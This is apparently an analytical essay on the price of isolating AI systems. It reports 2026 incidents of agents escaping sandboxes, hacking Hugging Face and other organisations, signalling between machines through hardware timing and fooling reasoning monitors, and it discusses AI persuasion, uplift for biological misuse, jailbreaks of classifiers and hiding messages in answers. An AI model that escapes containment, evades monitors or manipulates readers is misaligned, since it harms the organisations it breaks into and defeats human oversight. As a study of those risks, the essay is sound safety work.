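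To carry out the change, Anthropic dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and limited what its models can do with web-fetching tools. It also built tools that detect and block the behaviour it had found. These run during most evaluations and when employees use the company's most advanced models as agents. In Anthropic's tests they blocked every reported case, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that they would catch misbehaviour nobody has seen yet. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

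The evaluations that Anthropic gave up have value of their own. Developers compare their models on public tests of web search, which run on the live internet by default. A company that can't run these tests has a harder time showing customers how well its model searches. It also can't compare the model's scores with and without the web, a comparison that helps in estimating r.

On October 23, OpenAI announced its switch to training frontier models on an offline copy of the web. According to Business Standard, it had already reduced the connections from its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, but had kept some for metrics (tracking how a run is going), logging (storing what happened) and authentication (confirming who is allowed to use a computer). When OpenAI set agents to attack its research environment, they found flaws in almost all of these services and used them to get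 limited internet access.

OpenAI says it cannot yet isolate training completely, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. An operator that cuts all those connections also loses the alarms they carry, unless it brings the people and computers that respond to those alarms into the sandbox. Released products also stay connected. OpenAI's announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, distinguishes research settings from customer-facing ones, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

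The red-teaming behind this decision used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million, though OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. The tests showed that some agents could escape from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program from the physical computer. Other agents sent messages between supposedly separate machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI repaired the flaws, sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the core of the Linux operating system, and built new detectors for hidden communication.

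One round of attacks does not settle whether a sandbox is secure. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. Difficult routes may still exist, and the company accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses that are now unknown. It has reserved substantial computing power for continuous red-teaming, so an operator following its example should budget for this every year.

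Nobody yet knows how well training models offline works compared with letting them use the open internet, according to UNN, citing the news site TechCrunch. Stored pages don't change while a model is reading them, and a simulated shop may lack the faults of a real one. If such differences made a finished system worth 5 per cent less to the software firm once connected, the firm would lose $500,000 a year, half its total budget for M. The loss would continue for as long as the firm used that system, and the firm would never record it as a security cost.

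### The price of an air gap

OpenAI's offline training stops short of an air gap. Steven Adler told Fortune in October that with an air gap, research teams would practically have to move into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, which he called a huge overhead. He doubted that the security benefit would justify this, at least for a company that did it alone.

Adler did not quantify the overhead, but an anonymous OpenAI security engineer described some of the work that sandboxing would disrupt. According to UNN, the engineer wrote that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models learn. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the engineer still thought sandboxing was a solvable problem.

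Suppose a developer employs 2,000 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each, and an air gap makes them 10 per cent less productive. The developer then loses $100 million worth of work a year, not counting the cost of moving anyone. If the existing sandbox has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and the air gap would remove that risk entirely, the air gap is worth its cost only if a breach would do more than $5 billion of damage. In practice some risk would remain, and if the air gap only halved the chance of a breach, the damage would have to exceed $10 billion.

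Adler was talking about research on models that people keep changing. A firm that has finished choosing its model and only wants answers can put a few machines in a locked room down the corridor from its engineers, so nobody has to move to Iowa. The firm might pay one employee $100,000 a year to carry files in and out. The slower transfers would also reduce r. If they cut the system's $4.74 million sandbox yield by a tenth, the firm would lose another $474,000, so even here wages would be the smaller part of the cost.

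## How likely a breach is and how much it would cost

Isolation and monitoring are worth their cost only if they prevent enough damage. The operator therefore needs to estimate p, the yearly probability of a breach, and D, the damage a breach would do. Before 2026, operators had little to base these estimates on. Developers and testers have since published enough cases to calculate a few rates, but the two best-documented rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000.

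### Two rates from 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security-test runs for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems without permission. That is 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs.

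Three incidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true average were 0.6 incidents per 141,006 runs, three or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing both averages by the number of runs gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 6 incidents per 100,000 runs. Four runs attacked the same organisation, so the three incidents involved six runs, or 4.3 per 100,000.

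AISI's *Incident Report* implies a much higher figure. In July AISI tested seven models on a security challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs (8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented people to press for its approval, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs. Its count includes failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions.

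Most of the gap probably comes from differences in internet access. AISI deliberately left the internet on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Anthropic's tests also ran without such filters, but Anthropic believed the tests were sealed off from the internet, and its models reached it only because of a mistake in a partner's set-up. Anthropic's rate therefore combines the chance that a run had an open route with the chance that the model misused it, while AISI's reflects only the chance of misuse. If Anthropic's models misused open routes as often as the models in AISI's test did, the six runs would have come from about 73 runs with an open route, or one in 1,900 of Anthropic's runs.

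Mythos 5 produced 9 of AISI's 10 runs, or 21 per cent of the 43 it made. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other one in 35 runs, and the remaining five models produced none in 44.

The likelihood of a breach also depends on the task. AISI's challenge was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Something similar happened before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An operator who sets solvable tasks and lets the system give up should expect fewer breaches than these tests produced.

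Anthropic later rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

### Breaches found late

All these rates exclude undetected breaches. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system, collected more passwords and read one person's private information. The model stopped only when its computing budget ran out.

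Anthropic then searched its 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is less than one per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But the first stage of the search sent only 2 per cent of the transcripts for closer review, and the rest showed no sign of internet access that warranted it. Including the rest lowers the rate but doesn't show that the models behave any better when they have access.

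Victims don't always notice either. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had not detected the intrusion when Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face, however, noticed its intrusion before OpenAI, which was running the agents responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and by July 20 the company had traced the attack to its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp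 how much the agents were communicating.

Anthropic's October findings were milder but covered more kinds of work. Its models had run commands on a university's server, submitted a real government form and accessed public data that agencies charge for, according to Search Engine Journal. The Philadelphia police had marked the false homicide tip as spam and never forwarded it, but they called the two-month delay in telling them unacceptable. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, according to the Tribune. Calculating a rate from these cases would require knowing how many runs Anthropic searched to find them.

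The table shows how long it took to detect six breaches, or groups of breaches.

| Breach (2026) | Began | Detected | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April (the earliest) | July 24 | Up to about three months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 8 | July 19 | 11 days |
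| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |
| OpenAI model reaching the internet in training | September 20 | September 20 | Under 12 minutes |

Other cases have come out since July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says a second testing body reported intrusions alongside AISI on August 4. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, Meta's Muse Spark broke into an outside company during a test, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got past a sandbox's restrictions and copied test answers from a public site. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts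 to find four models* cites researchers who said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

An operator can correct for missed cases if it knows what share of breaches its search finds. If the search finds three-quarters of them, three found breaches imply about four in total. This correction fails if the worst breaches are the hardest to find, and one of Anthropic's tests suggests they may be. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the old incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

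### From a rate per run to a yearly probability

If each run has a chance q of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance p of at least one breach in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The software firm in the earlier example does 150,000 tasks a year, so at Anthropic's rate of 2.1 per 100,000, p would be 96 per cent for the year. At the bottom of the interval, it would still be nearly 50 per cent.

The firm should not adopt either figure. Anthropic had told its models to break into something and ran them without the filters that come with its released products. The runs that went wrong also took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a task that uses $10 of computing may well be much shorter. A rate per hour would account for this difference, but Anthropic has not published the total hours for all 141,006 runs.

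The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Copies of one model share the same weights, so if one copy will misuse a certain opening, the others probably will too. Copies may also help each other. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the 10 runs were not independent and the true interval is wider than 4.5 to 14 per cent.

Suppose an operator expects 10 breaching runs a year. If the breaches are independent, a year without any is very unlikely. If they come in groups of 100, a group occurs once every ten years on average, so p is about 10 per cent, but each breach involves a hundred agents and probably does far more damage. The average number of breaching runs is the same in both cases, so an operator that knows only the average cannot work out p.

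Rates also go out of date when the model changes. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Better training can lower the rate, as the drop from 80 to 30 per cent in Anthropic's simulation suggests. But a single good result is weak evidence of improvement. In one of the July incidents, an unreleased Claude model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

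### What a clean record shows

Suppose a sandbox has completed 1,000 runs without a breach. If the chance of a breach were 0.3 per cent per run, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. We therefore cannot rule out breach rates up to 0.3 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. At a million runs a year, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 breaches a year.

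After n clean runs, the highest breach rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 clean runs are not enough to show that.

The earlier example set p, the firm's chance of a breach in a year, at 0.02. At 150,000 tasks a year, that is one breach in about 7.4 million tasks. To show by the rule of three that the rate is no higher, the firm would need to run about 22 million tasks without a breach, which would take nearly 150 years.

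Runs that resemble one another provide even weaker evidence. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group of related observations and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If all 1,000 runs form one group and ρ is only 0.01, they count as about 91 independent runs, and the upper limit on the breach rate rises from 0.3 to 3.3 per cent.

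Each red-teaming run reveals more about a sandbox's security than a run of ordinary work, because the attackers look for weak points that ordinary work might not touch for years. A month of failed attacks by a capable model is better evidence that the sandbox is secure than a month of routine questions. How much better depends on whether the attackers are as capable as the system inside.

### Whether a proof could replace the record

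In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no general method can provide a mathematical proof that an AI system is contained. An operator therefore can't count on having such a proof when testing fails to show that a breach is rare enough.

The argument starts with a hypothetical perfect checker, a program that can read any other program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. Given any harmless program T and an input, one can write a new program that runs T on that input and does something harmful once T finishes. The new program does harm only if T finishes, so checking it would reveal whether T ever does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every T and every input, which is known as the halting problem. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist. Neither can a containment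 program that stops every harmful system and lets every harmless one run, because it would need such a checker.

This result, called undecidability, applies to programs in general, and people can still settle particular cases. Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, gives the example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify by reading its code. An imperfect checker can also be useful. If it rejects every program it can't show to be harmless, it will never let a harmful one through, though it will also reject many harmless ones.

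A sandbox can work without predicting what the system will do. In the proof, the harmful step comes after T has finished, so a barrier that blocks that step works whether or not T ever finishes. The operator then needs to know whether this particular barrier has a flaw. Engineers have answered narrower questions of that kind. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, has a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. Such proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware, and many leave out hardware timing, which OpenAI's red-teaming found agents could use to communicate.

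Yampolskiy would reply that the worst case matters most. He concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. For such a system, even a small remaining p may well be unacceptable. But the theorem does not give the size of p for any real sandbox, because it applies equally to one that fails every week and one that would last a thousand years.

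### The dispute over laboratory accidents

Biologists who study dangerous viruses have argued over the same kind of estimate. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby calculated the risk of experiments that could make influenza spread more easily between mammals. Accident records from high-containment laboratories in the United States implied about a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory-year that a worker would become infected. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5 and 60 per cent. Together these give each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. They then calculated p × D, with D as the deaths such a pandemic might cause instead of a dollar amount, and got 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

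Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who had done such experiments, replied that the accident rates did not apply to his laboratory because they came from other laboratories working with other microbes, and his own had extra barriers, specially trained staff and vaccination. He estimated the risk to be many orders of magnitude lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby had, but they stood by their estimate.

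Fouchier had a point, since an average over many laboratories can be badly wrong for one with better protection. But no single laboratory has a record long enough to show how much safer it is. After ten years without an accident, a yearly accident rate as high as 26 per cent is still plausible. Another way is to start from the average and lower it for each safeguard. Five safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold reduce it 100,000-fold if they fail independently, but by much less if one mistake can disable several of them.

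An AI operator can apply Fouchier's argument to the incidents of 2026. Anthropic found that the misuse filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, so a firm using that model could reasonably assume a lower incident rate. But three successes out of three are too few to justify a much lower rate, because a filter that misses 60 per cent of attacks would still block three in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The firm should also consider whether the mistake that opens its sandbox might also switch off the filter.

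### An estimate for the software firm

The firm has no breaches of its own from which to estimate p, so it has to combine estimates for each step of a breach. It could estimate the chance that the sandbox has an unnoticed opening at some point in the year, the chance that the system would then find and misuse it, and the chance that nobody would stop the system before it did damage. If these are 20, 25 and 40 per cent (all invented figures), p is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.02.

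Each part can be estimated from different evidence. Red-teaming and network checks help with the first, tests like AISI's with the second, and response drills with the third. The uncertainty is still large, because p is 16 per cent if all three guesses are half the true values and 0.25 per cent if all three are double.

A connected system needs no opening, so the first factor becomes 1. If the other two stay the same, p rises to 0.10, but they may not, because a connected system has more chances to misuse its access and is harder to monitor.

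### What a breach costs

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of the damage. An inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to OpenAI, they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some private test data ended up in a public data set. The agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

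The agents gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or data sets. If they had, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

No one has published a total cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimate that OpenAI's investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate leaves out staff time, Hugging Face's repairs, any losses at the four other services the agents hacked, and the pause in training. An operator should count the pause either in D or in M, the monitoring cost, but not in both.

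Anthropic's incidents were smaller. In the most serious one, according to Anthropic, its model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model also deleted some records. In another, a malicious software package stayed public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it.

D is the average damage per breach, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that of every 100 breaches, 80 would cost $1 million each, 19 would cost $50 million each and one would cost $4 billion. The average is about $50 million, the firm's figure for D, and $40 million of that comes from the $4 billion breach. If three breaches in 100 were that bad, D would be about $130 million.

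No breach disclosed so far has cost close to $4 billion, but that is weak evidence that a future one won't. By the rule of three, even after 30 breaches without a disaster, as many as one breach in ten could be disastrous, which would put D over $400 million. Infocom reports that an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warns that without immediate changes future incidents will do greater damage to exposed critical infrastructure. The incidents so far don't contradict that forecast.

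Damage also depends on how long a breach lasts, and detecting a breach does not end it. In the breach of September 20, when an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot, the alert came in less than 12 minutes. But the model kept working for nearly two and a half hours, until staff stopped it by hand, according to Clubic. The breach seems to have caused little harm, but some systems can do great damage in that time. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes.

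### What physical equipment adds

A system that controls machinery can injure or kill people, destroy the machinery and release dangerous materials. Staff can restore a deleted database from a backup, but they can't undo an injury, and a wrecked turbine may take months to replace. They also have less time to respond. A robot arm can hit someone in under a second, so an alert 12 minutes later would help only with the investigation.

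Suppose the software firm also let its system run a production line, and one breach in 50 reached the machines and caused $200 million of damage. That would add $4 million to D. This figure leaves out deaths. To account for them, the firm would need to either assign them a money value or set a separate limit on the risk.

The size of the equipment limits the damage. A laboratory robot with 50 millilitres of solvent can start a small fire, while a chemical plant with 50 tonnes of it can endanger a neighbourhood. Operators can also fit mechanical stops, pressure valves and emergency switches that work without software, so the system can't override them. These don't prevent a breach, but they can limit D even when the system fully controls the software. Anthropic has begun previewing a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, and its first users are research laboratories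 and advanced manufacturers.

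## Harm that leaves the sandbox in the answers

Even a sandbox that never failed would not eliminate H, the yearly harm from the answers, because people act on what they read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that a skilled enough system in a perfect sandbox might use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control.

Error, manipulation and misuse all contribute to H, but they need separate estimates because reducing one can increase another. For example, making a system more accurate reduces error but also makes its instructions more useful to criminals.

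Some of this harm is easy to count twice. In the earlier drug example, the firm paid for eight trials of drugs that didn't work, and we subtracted that cost when calculating what the advice was worth. H should include only the harm that such a calculation leaves out, such as injuries to patients. If the system persuades an employee to connect it to the internet, whatever it then does outside is a breach, so the operator should include that possibility in p.

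### Wrong answers

Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it stated figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. According to the *System Card*, the only way to tell was to recalculate the figures. Biologists reported invented citations and data, and estimates of the same quantity that changed from one session to the next. One outside team noted that the model often spotted a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

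Because the estimates change, an easy check is to ask the same question in several separate sessions and distrust any figure that varies between them. A consistent figure may still be wrong, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Readers often fail to notice errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that AI systems and people made in text conversations about politics. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. An engineer who can test a reported flaw is much better placed to catch an error than these listeners were.

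Suppose 2 per cent of the 4,400 reports that the software firm's engineers check each year recommend a repair that would break something. That is 88 bad reports. If the engineers catch 90 per cent of them and each of the rest costs $20,000, the yearly harm is about $176,000. If they are in a hurry and catch only 70 per cent, the harm rises to $528,000. (The rates and costs are invented.) An operator who asks the same staff to read twice as many reports may therefore far more than double H, because the staff may catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

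### Manipulation of the reader

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of them, a person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, the debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still moved ratings by 4.1 points more than they did.

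In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about decisions that people make once. A manager may sign a contract on the afternoon of the conversation, before the effect has faded.

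The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results don't show whether a system would slant its answers when someone asks it for a list of software flaws. The participants were also volunteers giving opinions in a paid study, and they didn't have to justify a change of mind to anyone. Still, world-class debaters could not match the AI in text conversation, which is the channel that most sandboxes leave open.

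A system can also manipulate people even if it is not good at arguing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes this risk in a system built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. If the system has much freedom in how it phrases the answer, it may choose a phrasing that makes the prediction come true. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail. People who ask about future risks usually want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

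No data exist that would let the software firm estimate this harm. If it guesses that a slanted recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading it into a $20 million mistake, that adds $20,000 to H. The guess could easily be ten times too high or too low.

### Dangerous knowledge

The best experiment on misuse, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless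 one used in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This was the study's main measure, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Errors seem to have limited the help. People using the models ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

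So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors of this kind. The models in the trial are now more than a year old.

Anthropic's evidence from June 2026 concerns a newer model and more skilled users. The company wrote in the *System Card* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can help them do more than they could alone. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

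One test behind that judgment was a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams included a plant disease specialist, but two of the other three beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. These results suggest that the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams, all of them had the model, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

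These findings are compatible with the trial's. Anthropic's testers with more expertise got more out of the model, while the trial's novices had to handle cells and pipettes with nobody to correct them. The danger from an answer therefore depends a good deal on who reads it.

Misuse harm should include only the danger the answers add. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some group carries out an attack costing $100 billion, and that a public AI service makes success 1.4 times as likely. The first two figures are invented, and the third applies a result about single laboratory tasks to a whole attack, which is a large leap. With these figures, the service adds 0.00004 × $100 billion, or $4 million, to H each year. If the multiplier is instead 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, the service adds $16.2 million.

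Only the software firm's own engineers read the system's reports, so the firm's main worry is a leak. A 1 per cent yearly chance that a criminal obtains a report on an unrepaired flaw and does $10 million of damage amounts to $100,000 a year in expected damage. Adding $176,000 for error and $20,000 for manipulation brings the firm's H to about $300,000 a year.

### Restricting readers and questions

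In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, each restricting misuse in a different way. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5, in which separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they find one, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

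Vetting readers sacrifices the value that the rejected ones would have received. Suppose the public service above could turn away 95 per cent of the dangerous users but would also lose a fifth of its honest business. Vetting would cut H by $3.8 million. If the service's answers are worth $10 million a year, it would give up $2 million and vetting would be worthwhile, but if they are worth $30 million, it would give up $6 million, which is more than vetting saves. Vetting also does little about error and manipulation, since a system can mislead an approved reader as easily as any other.

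Restricting questions sacrifices less value on average, but some users lose far more than others. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers, which switch requests to a weaker model, trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. If the weaker model's answers are worth 70 per cent as much (an assumed figure), the average loss is at most 1.5 per cent of the answers' value. But most requests about biology and chemistry go to the weaker model, and a laboratory whose sessions fall back 80 per cent of the time would lose 24 per cent. Anthropic admits that the classifiers catch harmless requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that trigger the switch "sometimes comically" broad.

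Classifiers can also fail to block a dangerous request. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a single method to defeat all of Fable 5's protections and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way round the safeguards). It also found that the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so the classifiers may have more to catch.

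### Checkable answers

An operator can lower the harm from error by using the system mainly for answers that someone can check, such as machine-verified proofs, but this means giving up most forecasts and most advice.

An AI system could manipulate its reader even through a correct proof. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), which looks at systems that answer only mathematical questions, warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in such a system to manipulate the user. A system could also add unnecessary steps to a valid proof, chosen to spell out a message. One remedy is to have a program check the proof and report only whether it is valid, so that nobody reads the proof itself. This works almost as well for someone who needs to know whether an encryption method is sound, but it removes nearly all the value for a mathematician who wants to understand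 why a theorem is true.

Checking that an answer is correct does not prevent misuse and may encourage it, because a criminal would pay more for a method of attack that comes with a test showing that it works.

### Counting the information in an answer

Shorter answers leave less room for manipulation or detailed instructions. We can measure this room in bits. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a choice between 2 carries 1 bit and a choice among 8 carries 3.

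Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A 500-word page has about 3,000 characters, so it carries about 3,000 bits.

| Answer | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| One of 8 options | 3 |
| A whole-number percentage | 6.7 |
| One of 1,024 options | 10 |
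| A page of prose | 3,000 |
| 200 pages of transcripts | 600,000 |

The page could carry more information if the system used odd wording to hide a message, up to about 20,000 bits if readers would accept any string of characters. A thousand yes-or-no answers together carry as much information as a third of a page. A user can extract a whole program from a system that only answers yes or no by asking "Is the first bit of the program a 1?", then asking about the second bit, and so on.

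An answer's length in bits limits how much information it can contain, but not how much harm it can do. "Yes" is a one-bit answer to "Is this bridge safe?", and if it is wrong, people may die. A bare "yes" also gives an engineer no reasoning to check, so shortening an answer can increase the harm from error while reducing the harm from manipulation.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' typical message length and speed, so that it wrote about 55 words every 92 seconds instead of 294 words almost at once. The limits reduced its effect on opinions by less than a third, from about 14 points to about 10, level with the coached debaters. They reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation by about two-thirds, from about 37 to 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. The researchers changed length and speed together,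 so we can't tell which mattered more.

### Two designs for a safer oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design oracles that would be useful but have no reason to manipulate anyone. As a worst case, they assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released. They also assumed that it acts to maximise its reward, a score its designers control.

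A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, a random process decides whether to hide the answer. Usually the answer isn't hidden, and the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Occasionally the process hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the prediction against what happened. The reward is I × S, where S is the score for accuracy and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if it wasn't. An answer that talks its readers into releasing the oracle therefore earns nothing. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be hidden, so it does best by always giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

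The score has to reward honest estimates. One way to do this is to penalize the oracle by the square of its error. If a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a prediction of 6 has an average penalty of 4, while a prediction of 8 has an average penalty of 8. The oracle does best by reporting the average.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would otherwise have made 6, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, people read this, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right when people read its prediction would say 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but it would have caused part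 of the profit it predicted. The counterfactual oracle doesn't manipulate the result like this, but its forecast is off by 1.8 because it predicts what the company would have made if nobody had read the forecast.

The design has other drawbacks. The operator must be able to measure the outcome automatically, so an oracle asked whether a treatment works gives useful answers only if someone tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if the process hides one in a hundred, it takes 50,000 questions to provide 500 lessons. And the operator can't ask a second oracle the questions whose answers were hidden, because the first might then predict the world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, which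 should avoid losing real answers.

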